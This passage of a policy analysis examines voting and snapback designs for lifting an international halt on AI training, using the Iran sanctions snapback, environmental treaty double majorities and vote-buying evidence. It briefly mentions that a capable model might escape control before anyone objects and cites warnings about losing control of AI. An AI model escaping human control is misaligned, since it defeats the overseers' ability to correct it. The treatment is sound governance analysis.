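France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They accused Iran of holding more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed and of restricting inspections. They had threatened to act by the end of August so that the process would finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. The snapback procedure was also due to expire that month.

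The three governments offered to extend the deadline instead if Iran resumed negotiations, met its inspection obligations and addressed their concerns about its highly enriched uranium (Davenport (2025), in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*). Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how to resume cooperation, but the Europeans considered this insufficient, partly because the agreement set no dates for access to nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June.

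South Korea, as Council president, put the draft to continue the relief to a vote on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. It needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. Security Council Report had expected the United States to veto the draft if it got nine votes.

On 26 September, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese draft that would have extended the relief by six months. The vote was again four in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The sanctions were due to return at midnight GMT at the start of 28 September, which was 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*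 (2025). Some accounts therefore give the date as 27 September and others as 28 September.

The default decided the outcome even though nobody needed a veto. If the Western governments had instead needed a new resolution to impose sanctions, and every member had taken the same side, the nine opponents of relief would have been just enough to pass it. But Russia or China could have vetoed it.

### A legal return without full enforcement

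Russia and China denied that the Europeans had the right to use the procedure. Russia argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute process and failed to meet their own obligations. Mishra's *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* reports the British ambassador's reply that the resolution required only a participant's notification. After the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

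Iran also called the process void. It announced that it would suspend its new arrangement with the IAEA, although its president said that Iran would stay in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The threat of snapback may have helped bring about that arrangement, but using it put the arrangement at risk.

The returning resolutions also revived a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to monitor violations. The Secretary-General proposed experts, but the Council could appoint them only by consensus and never did, so the panel did no work for a year. In September 2026, Russia and China opposed a push to reactivate the committee, which came a day after the IAEA's Board voted to refer Iran to the Council (Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

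On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the Iran sanctions panel's mandate by a year. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). Russia argued that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that the meeting had no legal basis (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

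Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the sanctions remain in effect. They have no end date, so Russia and China could not end them with a veto. The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September, so the two states could end the monitoring by blocking its renewal. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States might set up their own monitoring team, as happened after a Russian veto ended the panel on North Korea in 2024, though such a team would have less claim to be impartial.

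An AI halt could fail in the same way if the rules continued by default but the inspectors' mandate did not. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China must agree on the head of the technical body, so either might be able to keep that post vacant. Drafters could avoid both problems by giving the inspectors a permanent mandate and keeping officials in their posts until the parties agreed on successors.

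The Iran case is strong evidence that a snapback can restore a legal rule over the objections of two great powers. It is much weaker evidence about whether the restored rule changes anyone's behaviour, because the effect of the sanctions is hard to separate from the effects of the June 2025 strikes and the war that began in 2026, which affected Iran's nuclear programme far more directly than a Council vote.

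### A snapback for resumed training

The parties could combine dual-key consent for lifting a halt with a right for either key-holder to restore it. This design is a suggestion and goes further than MIRI's draft, in which emergency threshold changes lapse after 30 days without approval. It would work in four steps:

1. The United States and China both agree in writing to a higher compute ceiling.
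2. Either government may later notify the technical body that a condition for the higher ceiling no longer holds.
3. Developers suspend all training above the old ceiling, and the two governments have 30 days to vote on continuing the permission.
4. The old ceiling returns unless both vote to continue.

The immediate suspension differs from the Iran procedure, which left sanctions relief in place during the 30 days. If training could likewise continue for 30 days, a cluster with the 1.25 million H100-equivalents from the earlier veto example could complete about 32 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, or one run of more than 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the treaty also copied the 35-day dispute process, the developers would have 65 days and could do more than twice as much training.

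The right to restore the halt would offer some protection against a mistaken decision to lift it. In the earlier example with invented figures, both governments would approve dangerous training 4 percent of the time. If they reviewed the permission a year later, and their new mistakes were independent of each other and of the earlier ones, the chance that dangerous training began and then passed the review would be 0.16 percent. The real chance would be higher, because governments that relied on a flawed test once might well rely on it again.

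Safe training would also be easy to stop. If each government wrongly objected 20 percent of the time, as in the same example, safe training would pass all three reviews only 26 percent of the time. Companies might hesitate to spend billions of dollars on training runs that either government could interrupt. Some supporters of a halt would welcome that hesitation, but companies would press their governments to give up the right to stop training before it resumed.

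In Galbraith's account of bargaining, a trigger termination makes a hesitant government more willing to agree at the start, because it can get out later. In the Iran deal, this helped to secure limits on a nuclear programme. The same effect is a less obvious risk in a vote to lift an AI halt, because a government with doubts about safety might approve a resumption of training that it would otherwise have blocked, trusting that it could restore the halt in time.

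The alternative could be worse, however. If both governments had to consent to restoring the halt as well as to lifting it, a government that changed its mind after the first training runs could not bring the halt back if the other vetoed it. Drafters who simply required joint consent for every decision would create this problem, perhaps unintentionally.

### Misuse of the right to complain

Either government could complain for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose an American company finishes a large run in March and a Chinese company expects to finish a similar one in June. The United States could restore the halt in April and leave only the American company with a new model. To prevent this, the treaty could require both countries to suspend use of models trained under the higher ceiling as soon as either complained.

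Even an unused right to complain gives its holder influence. Galbraith expects states with such a right to threaten termination to shape how others carry out a resolution or to demand changes to it. The United States or China could use such a threat to ask for trade concessions whenever the other had an important training run under way.

The treaty could limit this pressure by requiring a complaint to cite a failed safety test, a serious accident or an inspectors' finding, rather than only a government's belief. But this stricter standard would also stop a government from acting on intelligence it could not share. As a compromise, the treaty could allow each government one complaint a year based on belief alone and require published evidence for any more.

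Galbraith's advice to require more than one state is hard to apply here, because there are only two key-holders and requiring both would remove the unilateral right. The drafters could instead require one government and the head of the technical body to act together, provided that neither government could easily remove that official.

Compliance would also be harder to secure than in the Iran case. Russia and China could reject the snapback without changing any weapons programme of their own. Under a halt, the government that lost the vote would have to stop its own companies from training AI models. If it refused, the other government would have little reason to keep obeying the restored halt.

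### What a restored halt could not undo

Resolution 2231 restored the sanctions "in the same manner as they applied before", but it could not return Iran's nuclear programme to its earlier state. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The IAEA has not been able to verify what has happened to that uranium since.

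A trained AI model would be harder to control than uranium. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a file that someone can copy while leaving the original intact. Inspectors could seal the known copies but could not prove that no others existed. Researchers would also remember the methods they had developed, and any new chips would remain.

The protection for existing contracts in paragraphs 14 and 15 would be a poor model for a halt. It spared companies that had relied on the sanctions relief in good faith, but an equivalent rule for AI would let companies keep using models trained before the complaint, including any that prompted it. Compensating the companies would be safer than exempting their models.

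Drafters could limit what a restored halt cannot undo by having development resume in steps. The parties might raise the ceiling tenfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and require inspectors to hold the weights of each new model until evaluators had tested it. If either government then restored the halt, the new models would be in known places and less capable than models trained after a hundredfold increase. Evaluators could still miss a dangerous ability, and a sufficiently capable model might escape control before anyone filed a complaint.

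The right to restore the halt should also last as long as the permission to train. The Iran procedure expired after ten years, so the European governments had to use it by October 2025 or lose it. A similar deadline in a halt treaty would pressure a government with doubts to restore the halt just before its right expired, even if another six months of testing could have resolved those doubts.

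## Double majorities and equal blocs

If only the United States and China decide when to lift a halt, the other parties can neither lift it nor prolong it. A double majority would give them a say by requiring a proposal to win two separate counts, such as one of states and one of financial contributions. A state with little weight in one count may still matter in the other.

The Council of the European Union passes most laws by double majority, which requires at least 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Forethought also lists the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, which needs three fifths of its members and 85 percent of the votes to amend its founding agreement. Two environmental bodies are closer precedents for a halt, because each had to satisfy a few rich states and a much larger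 number of poorer ones whose cooperation it needed.

### Sixty percent of states and sixty percent of the money

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries. The World Bank set it up in 1991 as a three-year pilot with the UN Development Programme and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The World Bank weights votes by each country's share of its capital, which favours donors, and developing countries wanted more democratic decisions. A restructuring of the GEF in 1994 replaced the Bank's voting system, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025). Representatives of 73 states accepted the new founding text in Geneva that March, as GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2011) records.

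Under that text, the GEF's Council can hold a formal vote if it fails to reach consensus. A proposal then needs the support of 60 percent of the participating countries, and its supporters must also account for 60 percent of all contributions. Donors that have given more than 40 percent of the money can therefore block a project, as can recipients that make up more than 40 percent of the participants, however little they have paid.

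The Council has 32 members, most of whom represent a constituency, a group of countries that share a seat. GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)* lists 14 members from donor constituencies and 18 from recipient constituencies on a sister council that governs two climate funds. The division of seats affects who takes part in the discussion more than it affects a formal vote, because a formal vote is counted once by the countries each member represents and once by the money those countries have contributed.

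### Seven developing members and seven developed ones

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 its parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries meet the costs of complying.

The Fund's Executive Committee has seven developing and seven developed countries as members. Each group chooses its own members, and the chair alternates between the groups every year. If the committee cannot reach consensus, UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* requires a proposal to win two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. According to UNEP's *Executive Committee*, the purpose is to prevent either donors or recipients from dominating.

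When all 14 members vote, a proposal needs ten votes, with at least four from each group. Any ten votes must include at least three from each group, so the four-vote requirement changes the result only when one group votes unanimously in favor and the other splits three in favor and four against. Any four members of the same group can block a proposal, as can any five members of the committee.

No donor can block a decision alone. If the United States votes no, four other donors and six developing countries can still approve a project. Equal blocs protect each group as a whole, but they protect a single state only if its group is very small.

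### Votes weighted by the chemicals being restricted

Before 1990, the Montreal Protocol's voting rules gave weight to how much of the restricted chemicals each country consumed. This is the closest precedent for basing votes on compute, although a halt would restrict training rather than the chips themselves.

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) let its parties adjust the required cuts, and an adjustment bound every party, including those that had voted against it. If the parties could not reach consensus, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of those voting, and its supporters had to represent at least half of all the parties' total consumption. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so CFCs that an American factory sold to Japan counted toward Japan's consumption.

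One decision had a higher threshold. The Protocol scheduled a cut in CFC consumption to half the 1986 level from July 1998, unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. This threshold applied to strengthening the cut as well as weakening it. By March 1990 the parties were preparing much faster cuts. Their legal drafting group concluded that replacing the scheduled cut needed supporters with two thirds of consumption, while a complete phase-out of the same CFCs by 2000 needed only half (UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*). A single high threshold for changing a compute ceiling would likewise make the ceiling harder to tighten as well as to loosen.

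The Protocol's entry into force also depended on consumption, since it required ratification by at least 11 states with two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. An earlier draft had used production instead, and would have let countries with 40 percent of it block the treaty. Days before the signing, the United States proposed lowering that threshold to 10 percent, so that its industry would not face competitors in countries outside the treaty. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* reports that the Soviet Union supported the idea. New Zealand's chief delegate, Tom Clarkson, compared it to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch."

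Clarkson's comparison also fits votes weighted by compute, but the Protocol limited the incentive it created to consume more CFCs for votes. From 1989 most developed countries could not lawfully consume more than they had in 1986. Developing countries could still increase their consumption to 0.3 kilograms per person, so a country of a billion people could have reached 300,000 tonnes a year, well above a disputed 1990 estimate of 200,000 tonnes for all developing countries combined. A halt on training would not limit chip purchases unless the drafters added such a limit.

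### What replaced the consumption count

The parties removed the consumption count from the Protocol's text when they amended it in London in June 1990. The 60 parties then accounted for over 90 percent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, but two newly industrialising countries with more than a third of the world's people had not joined (UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990)). These were evidently China and India. UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, told the meeting that there could be no meaningful Protocol without full agreement on incentives for such countries. Votes based on current consumption offered them little, because the threat they posed to the ozone layer came from what they might consume later.

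Negotiators had drafted two alternatives in March. One kept the consumption count and also required approval by two thirds of the developing countries voting. The other deleted the consumption count and required only two thirds of all parties. The amendment adopted in London, reproduced in UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990), deleted the count but required two thirds of all parties, a majority of developing parties, and a majority of the others. The parties used the same formula for decisions about the Multilateral Fund.

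In any case, the old count by consumption would have worked badly as the treaty succeeded. For the chemicals added by the London amendment, the treaty required developed countries to end consumption by 2005 at the latest and gave developing countries ten more years. If everyone complied, developing countries would eventually have accounted for all the remaining consumption and so had complete control of that count. Compute would not disappear this way under a halt, because owners could still use their chips for permitted work.

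The London change is good evidence that states with most of a restricted resource will sometimes give up voting power based on that resource to bring others into a treaty. It is weaker evidence that the United States would give up such power for an AI halt. China and India had bargaining power because they could make CFCs themselves. Most countries without frontier AI cannot make advanced chips, so they have less. The parties in London also wanted to tighten the restrictions. A government that fears being outvoted on resuming AI training has more at stake than one that fears a faster phase-out of a chemical with substitutes.

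### How often anyone votes

Formal votes under these rules have been rare or nonexistent. Kemp (2014), in *Framework for the Future*, found that the GEF and the Montreal Protocol had passed all their decisions by consensus. Kemp also cites a study of international institutions in which 79 percent practised consensus, though only 47 percent had it in their written rules.

Kemp argues that a voting rule matters even if nobody uses it. A state that can veto a decision has little reason to compromise, but one that expects to lose a vote may settle for a smaller concession. On this view, the double majority affects bargaining by determining which states the others need to persuade.

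The record does not show how a great power would react to losing a formal vote under either rule. One hint comes from the UN climate talks, which have no agreed voting rule and work by consensus. In 2012 the conference declared an agreement over Russia's objections, and the next year Russia blocked the work of one of the negotiating bodies for two weeks. If China lost a vote on lifting a halt, it could respond by resuming training and ignoring any remaining limits.

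### Two counts for the five parties

The GEF's second count could use compute instead of contributions. In the five-party example, the United States has 75 percent of compute, China 15, the European Union 5, the Gulf states 3 and all others 2. The table compares rules for lifting the halt. Each party casts one vote in the count of parties. The last column assumes every party votes yes or no at random.

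| Rule | Smallest coalition that can lift the halt | Who has a veto | Chance of passing (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of parties, 60% of compute | United States and any two others | United States | 34.4 |
| Two thirds of parties, half of compute | United States and any three others | United States | 15.6 |
| 60% of parties, 88% of compute | United States, China and any one other | United States, China | 21.9 |
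| Dual-key consent | United States and China | United States, China | 25.0 |
| Majority of frontier states, majority of the rest | United States, China and two others | United States, China | 12.5 |

Under the 60/60 rule, the United States meets the compute requirement alone. The other four parties together have only 25 percent of compute, so they cannot use that requirement to block a proposal. China's 15 percent gives it no more influence than the Gulf states have with 3 percent. The original Montreal thresholds, in the second row, make resumption harder but still give only the United States a veto.

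The result is starker if "all others" consists of 150 states that vote separately. A proposal then needs 93 of the 154 members. The United States could lift the halt with 92 small states, over the objections of China and 60 others. China would need 61 allies to stop it.

Raising the compute requirement to 88 percent gives China a veto and also requires support from other states. But as in a single weighted vote, China would lose that veto if its share of compute fell far enough.

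### Equal blocs with two frontier states

Separate majorities avoid this problem. Suppose the treaty puts the United States and China in a frontier group and everyone else in a second group, and requires a majority of each. A majority of two is two, so both must agree. This has the same effect as dual-key consent, but also requires most of the other parties to agree.

This is much better for the second group than watching the two key-holders decide. If the European Union, the Gulf states and 150 others vote separately, 77 of them can approve resumption and 76 can prevent it, so no small state has a veto of its own.

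If drafters also copied the Multilateral Fund's overall two-thirds requirement, a decision would need the votes of 103 of the 154 members. The United States and China would then need 101 others, and 52 could stop them. Drafters might want that extra protection, but they should choose it deliberately.

If the two blocs had equal numbers of seats, a committee with two frontier members would have two members from the rest of the world. A majority of two is both, so each of the four could block resumption alone. Two governments elected for a year or two would have the same veto as the United States and China, and either might use it to ask for favours. If the rest of the world had a larger delegation that decided by majority, none of its members could block resumption alone.

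Giving the groups equal vote totals would not be enough to ensure that both had to consent to lifting the halt. The World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, which insures foreign investments, has adjusted votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals. If a halt treaty gave its groups equal totals but required only a simple majority overall, the other states, voting together, could lift the halt with the support of either the United States or China alone.

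### The Seabed Authority's chambers

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, divides its Council into four chambers. Three have four members each: the largest consumers of the minerals found on the seabed, the largest investors in seabed mining, and exporters of those minerals. The fourth consists of the developing states among the other 24 members. Substantive decisions generally need two thirds of the Council and, according to Forethought, a majority or a tie in each chamber.

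Letting a proposal pass on a tied vote would be a serious mistake in a frontier group of two. If the United States voted yes and China no, the proposal would pass, so neither would have a veto. A treaty would therefore have to require a majority in favour.

Membership in a chamber need not depend on existing output, since states joined the investors' chamber on the basis of their investments, before commercial mining had begun. An AI treaty could likewise create a chamber for states that supply chips and chipmaking machines, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, but each extra chamber adds another group that can block resumption. Even with its chambers, the Authority has not brought in the United States, and Forethought attributes this to the absence of weighted votes.

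### Who decides which group a state belongs to

The Montreal Protocol used a partly numerical test to decide which parties belonged to the developing group. A party qualified if it was a developing country and consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person. Under the London amendment, it could qualify when it joined or at any time until 1 January 1999. The Protocol did not define "developing country", so the test still left room for judgment. At the London meeting, a delegate from a developing country outside the treaty complained that his country fell awkwardly between the two groups because of its consumption.

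A treaty could similarly place a state in the frontier group if it held a certain share of the world's compute. This would bring back the dispute over whose chips count, though only for states near the threshold. Those states could have a strong incentive to cross it. The European Union, for example, would have one vote among many in a group of 152, but in a frontier group of three it would break any tie between the United States and China.

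Its admission would also end their vetoes, because a majority of three is two and any two of the three could supply the frontier group's approval. A rule that appeared to require dual-key consent at signing would no longer do so, even though its wording had not changed.

Moving a party from one group to the other changes both groups. If the European Union joined the frontier group in the five-party example, only the Gulf states and "all others" would remain in the second group. A majority there would require both, so each would gain a veto, while the United States and China would lose theirs. Counting the 150 small states separately would prevent the second group's vetoes, but would not restore those of the frontier powers.

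A safer version would require every frontier state to agree, while keeping a simple majority for the rest. Each new frontier state would then gain a veto without weakening those of the existing ones, but deadlock would be more common.

Who controls admission to the frontier group also matters. If the group chose its own members, it could exclude a rival indefinitely. If all the parties chose them by simple majority, they could fill the group with friendly states and outvote the United States or China under the ordinary majority rule. Requiring the same double majority for admission as for resumption would prevent this, but it would let either existing member keep a newcomer out. Having inspectors apply a numerical test for membership would limit such favouritism.

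The treaty also needs a rule for states whose share of the world's compute falls. Suppose a state needs 10 percent to count as a frontier state, and China drops to 9 percent because American companies have bought more chips. The United States would then be the only frontier state and could form the group's majority alone, so China would lose its veto over lifting the halt. Drafters could prevent this by letting states join the frontier group during a halt but not removing them just because their share has fallen.

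## When the states that vote gain from resuming

Compute-weighted votes, dual-key consent and a separate frontier group all give the states with the most chips a large say. A common objection is that these states have a conflict of interest. It has three premises: they would profit most from resuming, the risks would fall on everyone, and nobody should judge their own case.

### Who would profit from resuming

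A halt would cost chip owners money, but they could still use their chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models companies that divide their compute among serving customers, training stronger models and safety research. In the baseline case, a racing company puts half its compute into training stronger models. Under a halt, it could offer that half to customers or safety researchers instead. Prices would probably fall as companies offered more capacity to the same customers, and the company would lose whatever it expected to earn from its next model. It would therefore press its government to resume, though less hard than if the chips had no other use.

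Governments care about rivals as well as revenue. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as:

Security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. A state that pauses alone loses security while its rival advances, but lifting a halt frees both. Suppose ψ is 1, American capability stands at 100 and Chinese capability at 90. If resuming would take them to 200 and 180, the American lead would double, so the United States would vote yes and China no. If it would take them to 200 and 195, the votes would be reversed. A leader may therefore prefer a halt that preserves its lead, and a state that is behind will favour whichever outcome helps it catch up.

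*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. If the winner has raced, both states face a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The paper's formulas imply that the leader in such a contest would pause even against a racing rival if the harm from losing control were at least 1.35 times the value of a safe win. The state behind would pause only if the harm were about 3.6 times that value, even if the leader had paused.

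These thresholds apply when each state chooses separately. If a vote binds both states, resuming adds the risk of catastrophe without changing either state's odds of winning, so in these formulas both always prefer the halt. That result is too optimistic because the model omits the benefit of getting advanced AI sooner, which is much of what a state would gain from resuming.

Gan does include a reward for speed. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. Gan attributes the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule to two causes, the contest for commercial leadership and each lab's counting only its own share of the danger. Removing only the contest closes over 90 percent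 of the gap if development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk, and 69 percent if it carries a 25 percent risk. When Gan averages over the order in which the two causes are removed, the contest's contribution falls to 65 and 44 percent, respectively.

A vote that binds every frontier state could weaken the contest in a similar way. But Gan's common rule is based only on the labs' own potential losses, and frontier states could likewise agree on a resumption that benefits all of them and harms everyone else.

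### When a vote departs from the common interest

Suppose that resuming brings each of the five parties a private gain proportional to its compute, and that each party would lose 100 in a catastrophe. All the figures are invented. A party that considers only itself votes to resume if its gain exceeds the probability of catastrophe times its loss.

| Party | Gain from resuming | Loss in a catastrophe | Votes to resume if the risk is below (percent) |
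|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| China | 6 | 100 | 6 |
| European Union | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| Gulf states | 1.2 | 100 | 1.2 |
| All others | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 |
| All five together | 40 | 500 | 8 |

Resuming is in the common interest if the risk is below 8 percent. The United States would vote for it at any risk up to 30 percent, because it receives 75 percent of the gains and bears only 20 percent of the losses. A party's vote matches the common interest at every level of risk only if its share of the gains equals its share of the losses.

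The next table shows what three voting rules would produce.

| Risk of catastrophe (percent) | Common interest | Majority weighted by compute | Dual-key consent | One vote per party, simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resume | Resume | Resume | Resume |
| 5 | Resume | Resume | Resume | Halt |
| 7 | Resume | Resume | Halt | Halt |
| 20 | Halt | Resume | Halt | Halt |

The objection is right about votes weighted by compute, which let the United States lift the halt at more than three times the acceptable risk. Equal votes produce the opposite mistake, because the European Union, the Gulf states and all others would gain little from resuming and so would keep the halt in place even when the total gains outweighed the danger.

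Dual-key consent does well here because China gains little from resuming and would refuse some risks that the United States would accept. But that result depends on counting every party's loss equally, and "All others" contains most of the world's people. If its loss were 600, the total would be 1,000 and the acceptable risk would fall to 4 percent. The United States and China would then both agree to resume at a risk of 5 percent, even though resuming would be bad for the world as a whole.

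The assumption that all states share the same risk fits loss of control best. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an arms race could cause humanity to lose control of AI. Other harms would be less evenly spread, since a state without frontier AI has more reason to fear military or economic domination than the state that would dominate it.

A shared risk can also fail to restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect on a competitor's decision to wait, because a competitor that waits suffers the same catastrophe if its rival goes ahead. With a veto over resumption, the risk can restrain a state, because its no vote can prevent the training. This holds only while that state expects the others to obey the halt.

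The rule against judging one's own case is the weakest premise. A court can replace a judge who has a stake with one who has none, but every state has a stake in this decision, even one that loses nothing under a halt. The states that would profit most from resuming also bear most of the losses from the halt, which some people take as a reason to give them more say.

### Aid to members of the Security Council

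States may also vote for reasons unrelated to the proposal, such as money from a government that cares about the result. The best-studied case is the UN Security Council, whose ten elected members serve two-year terms.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares American aid to developing countries when they were on the Council and when they were not, using data from 1946 to 2001. The analysis controls for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. A country's American aid rose by 59 percent while it was a member, although that estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

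The timing of the extra aid is more persuasive evidence than the average increase. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members received nearly 170 percent more American aid in the third of years with the most coverage, and essentially no extra aid in the quietest years. Countries campaign for seats years in advance, so they cannot know whether a major crisis will occur during their terms. Aid also rose in the year a country was elected and returned to roughly its earlier level after the country left the Council.

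The pattern for UN development aid was similar but weaker. The average increase was 8 percent, which was not statistically significant, but it reached 53 percent in important years. The effect seems to come from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

Power indices would not have predicted these payments. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation that gives each elected member less than 0.2 percent of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index. But a resolution needs nine votes, and the United States also values unanimity, because unanimous resolutions raise American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. A government that wanted legitimacy for resuming AI training might likewise pay for more votes than it needed.

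Later work mostly supports the link between membership and aid. *Foreign aid funnel?* largely confirmed the earlier findings by comparing countries' real Council membership histories with fictional ones, made by shuffling the dates of their terms. Misum (2022), a research centre at the Stockholm School of Economics, reports that during a country's Council term, more World Bank projects go to regions that share the leader's ethnicity. A government that sells its vote may therefore serve its own supporters more than the country as a whole.

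Dippel (2015) pointed out in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* that extra aid for members does not prove that anyone bought votes. Donors might be rewarding prominence, and most Council votes are unanimous. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Bilateral or Multilateral?* by collecting 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions from 1946 to 2015. Only elected members that voted with the United States received more money. The United States gave it directly to friendly countries and through the IMF and the World Bank to less friendly ones, where American voters were less likely to notice.

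States may also pay a veto holder not to use its veto. Dreher and colleagues quote a US congressman who said that the administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately after the Council authorised force against Iraq in November 1990. China could have vetoed that resolution but did not.

### Votes on the whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission is a closer parallel, because its members have argued for decades about whether to lift a halt. They voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986 and has no end date. Any country can join, each member has one vote, and lifting the moratorium requires three quarters of the votes. Few members catch whales, and some, such as Mongolia and Mali, have no coast.

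Critics have long accused Japan of using aid to recruit allies. Dippel found that Japanese aid to a country rose by about $9 per person in the year after it joined the pro-whaling side, rose by another $9 the following year, and then stayed higher. Small Caribbean islands account for much of this result. Aid from the United States, the United Kingdom and France fell by a similar amount, but it had started to fall before the countries changed sides. The cuts were therefore not necessarily a punishment for switching, and may have pushed the countries toward Japan.

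Japan denies buying votes. Its alternate commissioner argued in Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002) that anti-whaling India received 187 times as much Japanese aid as pro-whaling St Vincent and the Grenadines. The comparison is weak because India had roughly 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received about 50 times as much aid per person.

In 2010 *Sunday Times* reporters posed as agents of a billionaire who wanted anti-whaling votes. They filmed officials from six developing countries who indicated that any offer would have to exceed what Japan already gave them, according to Jamaica Observer's *Japanese vote buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010). Deutsche Welle's *Whaling commission moves toward transparency* (2011) cites a report that the United Kingdom, on the anti-whaling side, paid about €11,000 of Belize's overdue fees before Belize cast a decisive vote for that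 side.

Whatever Japan paid for, its side won only a simple majority for a declaration in 2006 and never came close to the larger majority needed to lift the moratorium. A high threshold makes vote-buying more expensive, which is a reason to use one for a halt on AI training. But the threshold did not settle the whaling dispute, and Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

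### Why the interested states will not step aside

The simplest remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, meaning that the interested party does not vote. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain, but the rule is neglected and does not cover decisions on sanctions or military force, where the stakes are usually higher.

Few members obeyed the abstention rule in its early years, and most of those that did were not great powers. Security Council Report lists India as complying four times, the United Kingdom three times and Egypt once. In 1960 Argentina cited the rule when it declined to vote on Israel's removal of Adolf Eichmann from its territory. When Russia vetoed a resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member objected that Russia should have abstained. The other permanent members may have feared later challenges to their own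 votes.

Russia's vetoes over Ukraine in 2022 revived interest in the rule. World leaders called for full adherence to it in September 2024. Nine states, some speaking for larger groups, repeated the call at a Council debate in November 2025, but none of the nine was a Council member. The Charter does not define "party to a dispute", so a government can argue that it is not one and that the rule does not apply.

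A halt treaty could define an interested state precisely, for example as one with more than 5 percent of the world's compute. In the payoff example, the United States and China would then have to abstain. The other three parties would lift the halt by majority only if the risk were below 1.2 percent, so they would reject many worthwhile resumptions. Recusal would also increase the incentive to buy those three parties' votes, and the United States could offer chips as well as aid.

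The larger problem is compliance. Recusal works for a judge because the court can enforce its ruling without that judge's help. If the United States and China were recused, they would have to enforce the decision on themselves without having voted on it.

Recusal is more practical for the scientists who judge the evidence than for the states that vote. A treaty could bar scientists with money in frontier AI companies from the panel that assesses safety, and require the panel to publish its findings before governments vote. The United States and China would keep their vetoes but would have to explain any vote that contradicted the panel's findings.

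### Disclosure

Powerful states give up less under a disclosure rule than under a recusal rule. In 2011 the Whaling Commission agreed by consensus that members must pay their fees by bank transfer from government accounts, which makes it harder for another country to pay a member's fees in cash. Parties to a halt could similarly publish any aid, loans and chip export licences they granted to other voting states in the two years before a decision.

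The evidence from Dreher and colleagues suggests that governments would switch to less visible favours, so the rule would also have to cover loans from international banks. Even then, an export licence granted as a favour might look like ordinary trade policy.

A secret ballot is another way to discourage vote buying, because a buyer could not check how a state had voted. Japan proposed one at every Whaling Commission meeting from 2001 to 2006. But Dippel suggests that secrecy could have made votes cheaper, since governments would no longer have faced public anger at home for supporting whaling. In a vote on AI training, secrecy would also hide from citizens whether their government had accepted the risk on their behalf.

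### Liability and shared gains

Liability would change a state's incentives without taking away its vote. In the payoff example, suppose the United States had to compensate the other four parties in full for a catastrophe. It would then vote to resume only if the risk were below 6 percent. That threshold is slightly stricter than the common interest requires, because the United States would still ignore the others' gains.

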